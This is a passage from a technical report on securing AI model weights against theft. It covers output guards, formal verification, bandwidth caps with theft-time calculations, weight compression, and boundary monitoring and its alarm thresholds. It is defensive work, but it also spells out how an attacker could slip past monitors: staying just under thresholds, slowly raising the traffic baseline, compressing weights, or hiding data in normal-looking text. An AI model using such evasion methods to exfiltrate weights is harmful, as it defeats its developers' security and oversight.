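Answers from a language model are much harder to screen. The guard can limit their length and characters, and it can require the cluster to send each answer as a list of token numbers, which a simple circuit can check. If the model's vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, each number carries up to 17.6 bits. A 750-word answer is about 1,000 tokens, so it can hold at most 2.2 kilobytes of hidden data, compared with 4.5 kilobytes if sent as unrestricted text. At a public service that sends a hundred million such answers a day, using token numbers raises the minimum time to steal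 the model from under five days to about nine.

Stricter rules on language would further reduce the capacity for leaks, since random tokens don't resemble an answer. But the guard would then have to assess meaning, which fixed rules do badly. The Australian Signals Directorate says there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data inside valid data, so equipment that handles complex data types can reduce the capacity for leaks but is unlikely to eliminate it.

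Arbitrary files can hide even more data. Images, office documents and program code have many fields that can vary without visible effect. Conversion removes some of this freedom, but a rebuilt image still contains millions of adjustable values. The guard can check little of an encrypted file beyond its size and signature, so the whole file may be stolen data. Operators should keep such files off the automatic route.

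### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on 4 August 2026, applies diodes and strict partitioning to a whole facility. RAND designed the facility for SL5 and for inference only. The design is meant to protect the confidentiality and integrity of the weights, the algorithms, and the data that users send and receive.

Partitioning means dividing the facility into separate areas, which RAND calls realms, so that control of one doesn't give an attacker control of the others. In a simple arrangement, one realm receives prompts, a second holds the weights and computes answers, and a third checks and releases the answers. Diodes lead from the first to the second and from the second to the third. An attacker who breaks into the receiving realm finds prompts but no weights. To steal the weights, the attacker must also take over the computing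 realm and get them past the release realm, using only the one-way messages the design allows.

RAND calls the rules for these messages cross-realm protocols, and the design requires them to be formally verified, meaning mathematically proven to have certain properties. The engineering method, which covers everything from the first concept to the circuits, leaves out any feature the facility doesn't need and reserves formal methods for the components that must be most trustworthy. Leaving features out also makes the proofs easier, because a checker for three numeric fields has far fewer possible behaviours than a program that reads PDFs.

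In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, presented in March 2026, Comer and Young derived constraints much like RAND's limits on connectivity, software and physical access. Like RAND, where Comer works, they were planning an AI data centre that has to withstand a state attacker. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that starts with the losses an owner wants to prevent and derives the constraints the system must obey. They mapped the data centre's processes, aggressively removed unnecessary steps and features, and then defined how each remaining controller should behave.

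The first two columns below give their choices, and the third gives the likely effect on a gateway.

| Topic | Choice by Comer and Young | Effect on a gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Delay-tolerant, intermittent | Requests can wait for slow checks, and a faulty guard can stop all traffic |
| Software and connectivity | Fixed software, no networking | There are no routine updates to screen, but known flaws remain until someone replaces the software |
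| Design | Custom, special-purpose | A few message formats are enough, so the guard can be small |
| Material flow | Restricted physical inputs | Fewer disks and spare parts need inspection |
| Staff | Minimal presence on site | Fewer people can carry data out or add a cable, but repairs take longer |

"No networking" is stricter than RAND's "limited connectivity", which allows a narrow data link. In both cases, much of the security comes from giving up things commercial customers expect. A public chatbot has to answer within seconds, and its developer changes the software often. Comer and Young concluded that the alternative, adding controls to a general-purpose data centre, has "limited upside".

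RAND's design also doesn't cover the training of new models. The SL5 draft has to allow for researchers who train models and change code constantly, so the operator can't freeze the software. A laboratory could use RAND's design for a finished model and still need a more flexible gateway for its research cluster.

RAND considers the technologies proven but recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step. This suggests that its confidence comes more from the individual technologies than from experience with a complete facility.

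### What formal verification proves

Testing cannot cover every input to a guard, because even a 64-byte record has 2⁵¹² possible values. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, to show that a design meets a written specification for every input. A guard's specification might require it to release either a record that fits the schema or nothing.

Proofs can also cover a protocol, which is a sequence of steps. Suppose a protocol should never release more answers than it has accepted prompts. Let *a* be the number of accepted prompts and *r* the number of released answers, both starting at zero. At each step, the protocol either accepts a prompt, which raises *a* by one, or releases an answer, which raises *r* by one but is possible only when *r* < *a*. At the start, *r* ≤ *a*. Accepting a prompt keeps this true, and so does releasing an answer, because *r*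 was smaller than *a* beforehand. Therefore *r* ≤ *a* after any number of steps in any order.

This guarantee is useful because it stops a compromised machine from sending out answers that nobody requested. If a second proof limits each answer to 4.5 kilobytes, then at most 4.5*a* kilobytes can leave. But an attacker who is also a customer can raise *a* by sending more prompts. At a busy public service, the proven limit is still high enough for an attacker to steal the whole model in under five days. The proof is correct, but the specification doesn't rule out theft of the model, which is what the owner cares about most.

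A proof also depends on its assumptions. Proving a protocol correct doesn't rule out faults in the chip that runs it, which is why RAND insists on a method that extends to the circuits. Even a proof about a circuit assumes that the factory made that circuit and that nobody altered it afterwards. A proof doesn't cover leaks through timing, heat or power consumption unless the engineers included them in the model.

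Srinivasan and Vasu prove in a preprint that a remote attacker has no channel to their receive-only terminal, but the result depends heavily on their definitions. They classify the terminal's connections by the distance from which someone can use them, and place the broadcast receiver among those that need a transmitter nearby. That leaves no connections in the remote category, so the result follows immediately. Yet an attacker on another continent could break into the broadcaster's network, steal its signing key and send the terminal a malicious update. This attack doesn't contradict their theorem, because they treat the broadcaster as trusted and count its compromise as a supply-chain threat.

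They acknowledge these limits and say they don't claim that the hardware is genuine or the software free of flaws. Srinivasan works for a company in the field, and a provisional patent application covers parts of the design, which is another reason to check the assumptions before relying on the theorem.

Verified components also depend on surrounding systems that usually haven't been verified. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers may target the clocks, monitoring tools and identity systems that a cross-domain solution uses. For example, if a guard accepts only recent approvals, an attacker who sets its clock back may be able to reuse an expired one, even though the guard's program works as proved.

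## Limits on outbound bandwidth

A guard checks the form of outgoing data, but an attacker can hide stolen weights in data of the permitted form. A bandwidth cap limits how many bits per second can leave the cluster, whatever the data contains. The cap works because a model is much larger than its answers. A 1-terabyte model takes up as much space as about 220 million answers of 750 words.

### From upload limits to the SL5 draft

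Most secrets, such as emails and source code, are small enough for a thief to copy in moments, but model weights are much larger. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), published by the non-profit AI safety group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt argued that a developer might therefore be able to limit the total data leaving its inference servers so tightly that an attacker who controlled every server still couldn't send out the whole model. He wrote that the basic idea was probably already well known and that he wasn't a security expert. He gave a 25 per cent chance that such limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60 per cent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

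The argument depends on how much text a model writes in its lifetime. Under a common rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, developers train a model on about 20 tokens per weight. Greenblatt expected a company's best model to generate at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens as it saw in training, and possibly far fewer, because a company with more demand would do better to pay for a stronger model. He concluded that the number of tokens generated might be close to the number of weights, which is the favourable end of his range. At the other end, the model would write 200 to 2,000 tokens per weight. He excluded cheaper models, which companies build for very heavy use. According to a reply under *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* on the forum LessWrong, the method makes sense only if total output and weights are of comparable size, unless the developer adopts more exotic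 measures.

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had put preliminary "egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold its weights. It described most of its new security measures as established good practice, but this one as more unusual and experimental. To set the limits, staff had to find out which data was leaving internal systems and why, and Anthropic says this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. The company also sees the controls as preparation for moving weights to air-gapped networks if that becomes necessary.

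Anthropic expects the limits to become low enough that stealing the weights before anyone notices would be "very difficult", even for an attacker who has otherwise compromised much of its network. In May 2025 this was still a goal. Anthropic's description gives no rate in bits per second, so outsiders can't calculate how much protection the controls provide.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues sets a stricter requirement for the cap. Anthropic's controls work together with detection, whereas control SC-7(10) in the draft requires a hardware limit on data leaving a Weight Enclave that prevents theft of the weights "even if attempts go undetected". Operators must still count and monitor outgoing traffic, and the underlying NIST control requires regular tests of whether data can get out, but the cap is meant to protect the weights if those measures fail.

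### How long a theft would take

The time an attacker needs to send a model through a capped link is

*T* = 8*S* / (*k* · *u* · *B*)

where *T* is in seconds. *S* is the size of the weights in bytes, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. *B* is the cap in bits per second, and *u* is the share of it that the attacker can use unnoticed. *k* is the factor by which the attacker can shrink the weights before sending them. If the attacker can use the whole link but can't shrink the weights, *k* and *u* are both 1.

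For *k*, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, though its main tests used small open models. The table applies the formula to a 1-terabyte model with *u* = 1.

| Cap | *k* = 1 | *k* = 16 | *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
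| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 14 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 5.8 days | 22 hours |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 58 days | 9.3 days |

An operator who plans with *k* = 1 may therefore believe that a 1 Mbit/s cap gives three months of protection when it gives less than a week. Planning with *k* = 16 or more is safer because none of these sources includes a value of *k* for the largest commercial models, and the attacker's methods may improve after the operator has installed the hardware.

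The other uncertain factor, *u*, favours the defender. A reader of Rinberg (2026), *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, suggested that somebody would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. That is surely right, so an attacker can't replace all the answers with pieces of the model. Greenblatt similarly notes that in subtler theft, users may complain if hidden data makes the answers worse. If the attacker can use only a tenth of the traffic, the theft takes ten times as long.

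Because traffic varies through the day, the operator has to set the cap above the average, which leaves spare capacity that an attacker could use. If a link has a cap of 1 Mbit/s and normally carries 0.4 Mbit/s, an attacker could fill the remaining 0.6 Mbit/s without altering any answers. Only someone who watches the total volume would notice. Output verification, the subject of *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), can reduce the share of bandwidth available to an attacker inside the answers themselves.

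A longer theft also gives the security team more chances to discover it. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed probability *p* of detection each day, so the attacker's chance of finishing is (1 − *p*)^*T*, with *T* in days. With *p* = 5 per cent, a theft that takes 9.3 days succeeds 62 per cent of the time, and one that takes 93 days less than 1 per cent. A fixed *p* is a simplification, since an attacker who sends less each day is harder to detect. Sending less also lengthens the theft, so the attacker's best pace depends on how good the monitoring is.

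Rinberg describes the cap as a way to gain time for detection and response. He distinguishes three speeds of theft. A fast theft is over before people can intervene. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, so people can stop it. A slow one takes so long, perhaps two years, that newer models have made the stolen one unimportant. In his view, the cap should turn fast thefts into intermediate ones, and monitoring should then turn those into slow ones. A slow theft is only safe if the harm comes from losing a lead over competitors. If the model could help someone build a weapon, it may be just as dangerous two years later.

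Attackers keep the data they have already taken. If the security team removes an intruder after a month and another member of the same group gets in six months later, the second theft can continue where the first stopped. Greenblatt suggests regularly rearranging the weights in ways that don't change the model's answers, for example by shuffling the order of its neurons. Pieces copied before and after a shuffle no longer fit together directly, so the attacker has to work out the new order or send more data.

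A bandwidth cap gives little protection to smaller files. Companies often adapt a model with a LoRA, a small set of extra weights trained for one task. Rinberg puts the usual size of a LoRA at 10 to 200 megabytes, and a 100-megabyte one takes just over 13 minutes to pass through a 1 Mbit/s link. If a company runs a public model with a private LoRA, only the LoRA is secret, so the size of the main model doesn't make the theft any slower.

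### A public service at full load

The cap can't be lower than the traffic that customers need. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give figures for estimating that traffic in a large inference cluster. They assume that each accelerator (a specialised AI chip) produces 2,000 tokens a second, close to a figure reported for servers run by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They also note that chatbots often send each token in its own message, with about 200 bytes of labels and punctuation around it.

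At full load, a cluster of 200,000 accelerators would produce 400 million tokens a second, though real services will usually send less. At 4 bytes per token, the bare text needs about 13 Gbit/s. An attacker who could use all of that capacity would move 1 terabyte in about 10 minutes. With 200 bytes of packaging per token, the traffic rises to 640 Gbit/s, which could carry 1 terabyte in about 13 seconds, and no security team could respond in time in either case.

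Most of the 640 Gbit/s is avoidable packaging around the tokens. Cankaya and colleagues call one token per message a worst case, and point out that a service can send ten at a time with little effect on users, which would reduce the total to about 77 Gbit/s. A computer outside the cap can also add the packaging, so that only the tokens cross, at 13 Gbit/s. But even a 13 Gbit/s cap is far too high to protect a 1-terabyte model.

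Actual traffic is probably much lower than this, although the public estimates are rough. Rinberg estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day, enough for an attacker to take a 1-terabyte model in a day. His calculation seems to contain an error. He starts with a trillion tokens a day at OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many developers' models. At his 2 bytes per token, that is 2 terabytes, but he writes 500 gigabytes. With his other assumptions unchanged, OpenAI would produce about 4 terabytes a day, and the theft would take about six hours.

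A commenter on the post used figures from Google and xAI to estimate that a data centre outputs 1 to 10 terabytes per day and that a leading model's weights take up 1 to 10 terabytes. Rinberg largely agreed. At these rates, sending out the weights would take between 2.4 hours and 10 days, or less if the attacker shrank them first. The commenter also quotes Anthropic's February 2026 risk report as referring to "multi-terabyte model weights", which fits the size estimate.

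For a large public service, a cap set just above normal traffic can prevent a theft that takes minutes, but not one spread over a few days. The cap still forces an attacker to take over a large share of the traffic, which is conspicuous.

### An internal research enclave

A laboratory that uses the model only internally needs much less bandwidth. A million answers a day, or 4.5 gigabytes, average about 0.42 Mbit/s, so the operator could set the cap at 1 Mbit/s, about 13,000 times less than the full-load public cluster needs for bare text. Stealing a 1-terabyte model would then take 93 days at *k* = 1, or 5.8 days at *k* = 16.

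A 1 Mbit/s link would not noticeably slow individual answers. A 4.5-kilobyte answer passes through in 36 milliseconds, and users would wait longer only when many answers arrived at once. However, a gigabyte of raw research output would occupy the whole link for more than two hours, so large files have to stay inside or leave on physical media.

Automated research could use up this advantage. Suppose a laboratory of the kind the SL5 draft is meant for runs 10,000 copies of its model as research agents, each writing 50 tokens a second, and sends all their output to computers outside the enclave. At 4 bytes per token, the agents need 16 Mbit/s. With that much bandwidth, an attacker could move the whole model out in 5.8 days, even at *k* = 1.

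Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to keep data inside the enclave. The laboratory can put systems that read a lot of model output there too, so their traffic never crosses the boundary. It can combine results before sending them, or send only the part that somebody needs. The protected model could also write a short plan for an experiment and leave the detailed work to less capable models outside, so that two pages might leave the enclave instead of thousands of pages of code and test results.

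Keeping reasoning tokens inside the enclave may save the most bandwidth. Many models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users often don't need to see it. If a model writes four tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer, this cuts the traffic by 80 per cent. Greenblatt would also keep rejected drafts inside when a model writes several answers and selects the best. He recommends storing this hidden text for later inspection and having another AI model monitor it. If a later request refers to earlier reasoning, the outside computer can send an identification number and the enclave can look up the text.

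All of this moves work into the enclave, where each added analysis program needs testing and signing and is one more program that an attacker might exploit. Greenblatt's alternative is an intermediate data centre for approved researchers, next to the one that holds the weights. It would have its own upload limit, so researchers could read large amounts of output without sending it to the outside world or sharing machines with the model.

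### Compressing the text

The operator can also compress the answers that have to leave. Greenblatt's method uses a second, weaker model whose theft the owner could tolerate, with one copy running inside the cap and another outside. The strong model writes an answer, and the inner copy of the weak model estimates how likely each token was, given the prompt and the text so far. Arithmetic coding then stores a token that had probability *p* in about −log₂ *p* bits. A token with a probability of 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes 10 bits. Either would take 17.6 bits if sent uncompressed as a token number.

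The outer copy of the weak model makes the same estimates and uses them to restore the exact text. The prompt doesn't have to be sent back out under the cap, because the outside computer already has it. Both copies must calculate exactly the same probabilities, since even a small difference can garble the rest of the answer.

Greenblatt thought it plausible that this method could reduce a token to 0.1 bits. As an example, he used GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, and assumed it would take up 100 terabytes. If it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, the compressed books would total 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size. Both the compression rate and the model size are generous assumptions. His colleague Fabien Roger tested the method on small models and got below 1 bit per token, but thought 0.1 unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books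 would be as large as the model. In the estimates discussed under Rinberg's post, a leading model is at most 10 terabytes.

Rinberg and four co-authors tested compression on two large collections of real chatbot conversations. An ordinary 7-billion-weight model compressed the answers to 18 per cent of their original size. Adding LoRAs specialised in subjects such as medicine and mathematics reduced this to 9 per cent. In practice, the system has to choose a LoRA from the prompt before it sees the answer, which raised the figure to 10 per cent. A service using this method could lower its cap on outbound data about tenfold without changing the answers.

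Larger savings require changing the text. The researchers had a model rewrite its answers to mathematics and programming problems as briefly as possible, then compressed the rewrites to about 3 per cent of the original answers' size. Rinberg says an attacker would need roughly twice as long as with exact compression of the same material. Users would have to accept terser answers or let a weaker model outside the cap expand them.

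The most extreme method resembles the game of twenty questions. A small model attempts a problem, asks a large model ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, such as whether it has set up an equation correctly, and then revises its answer. The large model's side can work out the questions in advance, so only the ten one-bit answers have to leave the enclave. In tests with Haiku and Opus, a small and a large model from Anthropic, Haiku used this method to solve 23 to 72 per cent of the problems it had failed alone on easier tests, and 7 to 38 per cent of those on harder tests.

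Rinberg says the method isn't ready for production. On the easier tests, Haiku did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so checking its own work, without Opus, accounted for much of the improvement. Ten yes-or-no answers can't supply a fact that the small model lacks, such as the square root of 17 to six decimal places. If the method worked every time, Rinberg estimates that an attacker would need 250 days to steal a 1-terabyte model from a service that now sends a terabyte a day.

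Rinberg's case for text compression depends on text being easier to compress than model weights, and the findings of Brown and colleagues cast doubt on this. If an operator compresses answers tenfold and lowers the cap accordingly, but the attacker compresses the weights sixteenfold, the theft still takes less time than a simple estimate based on uncompressed text and full-sized weights would suggest. Compressing answers is still worthwhile, because the attacker may compress the weights either way.

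### Enforcing the cap

An operator can set a rate limit in a server's operating system or a network switch within minutes, but an attacker who gains administrator rights on that device can remove it just as quickly. A software cap is useful against ordinary intruders and mistakes, but it can fail in the same attack that exposes the weights.

The slowest part of a link sets its hardware cap. If the only outgoing connection has a transmitter that can't exceed 1 Mbit/s, no command can make it faster. The operator has to choose the transmitter carefully, because many network components support several speeds and select one automatically. The cap needs to apply only to outgoing data. With separate inbound and outbound paths, prompts and training data can enter through a fast data diode while answers leave through a slow link.

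Greenblatt proposes several independent meters as well. Passive splitters in the fibre would give each meter a copy of the outgoing light, and each meter would keep its own total of the data sent. Ideally, different manufacturers would make the meters, so that one hidden flaw couldn't disable them all. The meters could show their totals to staff on a screen and have no network connection that an attacker could use. Counting bits is simple enough that an operator could build such a device from scratch.

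A fixed-speed link handles bursts of traffic poorly. The usual solution is a token bucket, whose "tokens" are permissions to send data, not units of text. Tokens build up at a steady rate *r*, to a maximum of *b*, and each bit sent uses one. In any period of *t* seconds, at most *b* + *r* · *t* bits can leave. With *r* = 1 Mbit/s and *b* = 1 gigabit, a user can send a 125-megabyte file in one burst after a quiet period. Stealing a 1-terabyte model would still take 93 days, because the burst allowance supplies only one of the 8,000 gigabits.

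The bursts require a link faster than *r*, so the cap again depends on a device that counts correctly. An operator can combine the two approaches by putting a token bucket with an average of 1 Mbit/s in front of a link that physically can't exceed 10 Mbit/s. If an attacker disables the bucket, the link still limits the rate, and the theft takes 9.3 days at *k* = 1 instead of 93.

The limit on total outbound bandwidth matters more than the limit on any one machine. If 10,000 servers each have a cap of 1 Mbit/s and the operator sets no overall limit, together they can send 10 Gbit/s. An attacker who controls all of them could take 100 megabytes from each and have a complete 1-terabyte model in just over 13 minutes. A cap on each server still helps because it stops a single compromised machine from using the whole link and makes unusual behaviour easier to trace. But the hardware cap should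 be at the common exit, and logs, backups and administrators' connections have to count towards it.

The same problem arises with several data centres. If ten sites hold copies of the model and each may send 10 Mbit/s, an attacker who has broken into all ten can take a different part from each and copy the whole model in 22 hours. Each site on its own would appear to have 9.3 days of protection. An operator should add up the caps of all sites that hold the same weights, or at least those that one attack could plausibly reach.

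### Choosing a threshold

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues say that operators should set the outbound bandwidth limit according to the size of the model and the attacker they expect, so that theft is infeasible "within acceptable time scales". They don't define an acceptable time, and they list the specific bandwidth thresholds among their unresolved questions.

An operator can rearrange the formula to calculate a daily allowance. For a 1-terabyte model with *k* = 16, the attacker has to send 62.5 gigabytes. If *u* = 1 and the transfer must take at least 90 days, the operator can let out at most 694 megabytes a day, or about 64 kbit/s. A laboratory that needs a million 750-word answers a day would send 4.5 gigabytes as plain text, more than six times this limit. Compressing the answers to a tenth of their size would reduce the total to 450 megabytes, which is within the limit.

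The same laboratory can't meet a two-year target, because its daily allowance would fall to 86 megabytes, enough for about 190,000 compressed answers. At *k* = 100, even the 90-day target allows only about 250,000. The laboratory would then have to send out fewer or shorter answers, move more of its work into the enclave, or accept a shorter delay and rely on its security team to stop the theft in time.

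## What boundary monitoring can and cannot see

A bandwidth cap gives the security team time to stop a theft, but the team has to notice it first. The gateway is a good place to look because all permitted traffic passes through it. For every transfer, the operator can record the volume, the destination, the time, the account or machine responsible and, if the data arrives unencrypted, the content.

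### What each record can reveal

| Record | Signs of theft | Thefts it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Extra data on top of normal traffic | Stolen data that replaces answers of the same length |
| Destination | A connection to an unfamiliar address | Transfers to an attacker who is also a customer |
| Timing | Transfers at odd hours or at suspiciously regular intervals | Transfers that follow the normal daily pattern |
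| Identity | One account or machine that sends far more than the others | A theft spread over many accounts |
| Content | Text that doesn't resemble an answer | Data hidden in text that reads normally |

Destination records are most useful where few destinations are allowed. If a research cluster may send data to only five addresses, one attempt to reach a sixth justifies an alarm. A public service gets new customers all the time, so an unfamiliar address there is only weak evidence of a problem.

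Identity records can help expose a theft in which no file leaves the cluster. In a distillation attack, a customer sends huge numbers of ordinary queries and trains a cheaper model on the answers. The answers are genuine, so they pass every format check. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging each user's queries and the model's responses as a first step towards detecting such attacks.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes two filters that check content with little compute. One looks for suspicious surface patterns, such as long runs of digits. The other uses a reference language model to measure the text's perplexity, or how surprising it is. If the reference model gives the *n* tokens of an answer the probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, the perplexity is (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*). Text whose tokens each had a probability of 0.2 has a perplexity of 5. Random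 tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 would typically score 200,000 or more. Both filters catch crude attempts, but a capable attacker can hide data while using only likely words. Recomputing the answers is a stronger check.

### How much leaves before an alarm

An intruder who fills a link capped at 10 Mbit/s with pieces of a 1-terabyte model can remove 4.5 gigabytes, or 0.45 per cent of the model, in an hour and 108 gigabytes, or about 11 per cent, in a day. A daily check of the logs may be enough at that rate, but not if the attacker can first compress the model sixteenfold, to 62.5 gigabytes. An alarm after one hour would then come when 7 per cent of the model had left. The whole model would be out in about 14 hours, ten hours before an alarm that came after one day.

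Model weights can keep leaving after an alarm until someone closes the link. If an alarm goes off after one hour and staff spend three more hours debating whether it is real, 29 per cent of the compressed model will have left. Closing the gateway automatically avoids this delay, but then every false alarm interrupts the service.

To raise an alarm, the operator needs a baseline, which is a statistical description of normal traffic. Suppose the link normally carries 4 Mbit/s, and the hourly average varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 Mbit/s. An intruder who fills the remaining 6 Mbit/s exceeds the baseline by twelve standard deviations and is obvious within the hour. One who adds only 0.5 Mbit/s is much harder to spot and can still send 62.5 gigabytes in less than twelve days.

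A simple rule would raise an alarm whenever an hourly reading exceeds 5.5 Mbit/s, three standard deviations above normal. If the readings are independent and follow a bell curve, this rule gives a false alarm about once a month and takes 44 hours on average to catch the slower intruder. A better rule uses a running total. Each hour, the monitor adds any excess over 4.25 Mbit/s or subtracts any shortfall, never letting the total fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total passes 4. During the theft the total grows by 0.25 an hour on average, so the alarm comes after about 16 hours, when the intruder has taken 6 per cent of the compressed model. False alarms come about once every two years.

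Real traffic is less steady. A new product that adds 0.5 Mbit/s of legitimate traffic will set off the same alarm in the same 16 hours. If the operator avoids this by letting software update the baseline every week, an intruder can raise traffic by 1 per cent a week, for a total increase of 68 per cent after a year, and the software will class all of it as normal. Changes to the baseline should therefore need a person's approval and an explanation, such as a new team or a new customer.

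Tests on a related problem show how much the alarm rule affects false alarms. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested monitors that audit a model's answers, using 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each model and setting. One monitor used an e-process, a running score of evidence that limits false alarms. If nothing is wrong, the chance that the score ever passes 100 is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts. None of the honest streams set off this monitor, but a simpler rule, checked after every answer, eventually raised a false alarm on nearly all of them.

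The e-process quickly detected every attack that ignored the seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. When attackers accounted for the seed, detection depended on the model and on how fast they leaked data. These results don't apply to gateway traffic, because a monitor that counts bytes measures a different signal and a run of 250 answers is short.

Thiergart and colleagues set no target for false alarms or missed transfers in the monitoring they require, but an operator can measure both. The operator can replay several months of recorded traffic through the monitor to find the rate of false alarms. A test team can measure missed transfers by sending dummy data through the gateway at various rates. If the monitor catches all of 50 such tests, the team can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 6 per cent of transfers of that kind, though a real attacker may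 use another kind.

### Why one crossing point helps, and what it leaves out

If a cluster has ten exits, each with its own log, an intruder can send a little data through each and keep the traffic at every exit close to normal. With one exit, the same data adds up in a single log. The operator can also check that log against an independent count. If the log accounts for 4.5 gigabytes in a day, including packet headers, and a separate meter on the outgoing fibre counts 4.8, then 300 megabytes left without being logged.

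Boundary monitoring must cover every connection to the cluster. MIRI, a non-profit AI research institute, examines a different situation in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, where an outside inspector monitors a data centre whose owner may cheat. It concludes that network taps work only if they intercept all or almost all communication with the AI chips. A laboratory monitoring its own gateway has the same problem if it forgets a maintenance link, because traffic on that link goes unmonitored.

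Even a complete record of north-south traffic, which crosses the cluster's boundary, captures little of what happens inside. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of data centres that train frontier models. It finds that the standards rely on a defended perimeter, whereas most traffic in a training cluster runs east-west between machines. Segmenting the internal network and inspecting traffic between segments becomes less useful, and the networks that join the chips have no points where anyone could inspect or block traffic. Monitoring tools from ordinary company networks may also be too slow.

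If 10,000 chips each have a 400 Gbit/s connection, the internal network can carry 4 million Gbit/s, which is 400 million times as much as a 10 Mbit/s gateway. An intruder could copy the weights from storage to another machine, compress them and cut them into pieces without sending anything across the boundary, so the gateway's log would still look normal.

The operator can cover part of this gap by logging a few important internal events. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that a training checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and recommends strict access controls on checkpoint storage. For encrypted weights, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, recommends logging each use of the key service for decryption. Servers need the key only when they load a model, so the log is short and unexpected entries are easy to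 spot. For especially risky models, the key service can stay offline until someone needs it.

Alarms inside the cluster are also more disruptive to act on. The Foundation notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an intrusion. Closing the gateway loses less computing time, because a training run inside can usually continue while the security team investigates.

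### Where encryption ends

A user's prompt and the model's answer are normally encrypted when they travel over the internet. Where the operator decrypts the prompt and encrypts the answer determines what a monitor can read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two arrangements.

In one design, the encrypted connection ends at the service provider, before the data reaches the model. The gateway can then read every prompt and answer, run content filters and check formats. It can also keep copies, which soon become a valuable target. A public service that sends a hundred million 750-word answers a day would store 450 gigabytes of answers daily, or about 40 terabytes in 90 days. The stored text would include medical questions, business plans and source code. A metadata record of 200 bytes per answer would need only 20 gigabytes a day.

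In the other arrangement, decryption happens only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor or AI chip whose memory even the machine's operating system can't read. The TEE encrypts the answer before it leaves, so a monitor at the gateway gets only ciphertext and its size, time and destination. Good encryption makes all data look random, so an encrypted piece of the weights looks the same as an encrypted answer. The operator also can't watch the program as it runs, because a TEE disables tracing and debugging.

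Security is another reason to accept this, besides privacy. The forum post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* argues that the hardware guarding users' queries can also protect the weights, so a thief would have to break the same protections to steal them. That makes a theft harder to begin. But if someone finds a flaw in the TEE, both the weights and the queries are exposed, and the gateway can't distinguish stolen data from answers.

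Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the secrecy of the weights and the secrecy of user data as independent, so an operator can keep the weights in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and still let the gateway read the answers. This seems sensible for a laboratory whose only users are its own staff. It also helps with a tension in the SL5 draft, where Thiergart and colleagues want chips to encrypt data before the host machine can access it, but also want operators to look for hidden data at the boundary. Both are possible if the encrypted path from the chip ends at a dedicated inspection machine.

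Boundary monitoring is harder for a public service that promises its users secrecy. Guo and Tomlinson list both end-to-end encryption and monitoring of input and output tokens among the measures data centres need to comply with privacy law, but a monitor outside the encrypted path can't read those tokens.

### Inspecting traffic without reading everyone's messages

One compromise is to put the inspection program inside a TEE too. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement containing a hash of the code it is running. The user's software checks this statement before sending anything, and encrypts the prompt so that only the attested program can read it. The inspection program examines the answer and passes only a verdict and a byte count to the gateway.

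Users then have to trust the inspection program, so they or their auditors need its source code and a way to confirm that the running program matches it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the source separately and check that they get identical files. Their design limits the program in the TEE to what inference strictly requires. An inspection program goes beyond this, so users would have to agree to it explicitly.

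Inspection in a TEE is also slow to change. Any new filter rule built into the program changes its hash, and the users' software must accept the new version before it can be used. The operator must also revoke the old version's access to the keys, or an attacker could run a version with a known flaw. Running inspection in a separate TEE limits the damage from such flaws, because they then expose answers but not weights.

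A less intrusive option is metadata accounting, in which the gateway compares the size of each encrypted answer with the number of tokens billed, without decrypting anything. If a customer was charged for 1,000 tokens, the answer should take up a few kilobytes, so a 5-megabyte answer is clearly wrong. This works only if the token count comes from a source the intruder doesn't control, and it can't detect stolen data sent in an answer of the expected size. Metadata can also be sensitive, because it shows who uses the service, when and how much.

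The operator can also store the encrypted answers and decrypt a few of them later. The TEE keeps each session's key in protected storage, and the gateway records a hash of the key during the session so that nobody can substitute another key later. Auditors then pick sessions at random, obtain their keys and read the answers. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes similar inspections between parties that don't trust each other, using random samples from records the owner has already committed to.

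Auditing a small sample of sessions can detect bulk theft. Sending 62.5 gigabytes in 4.5-kilobyte answers takes about 14 million answers. If auditors open one session in 10,000, they will open about 1,400 of these, and one that the recorded key can't decrypt is enough to start an investigation. Detecting data hidden in normal-looking text would need a better test. Because the audit happens after the data has left, monthly sampling would be too slow.

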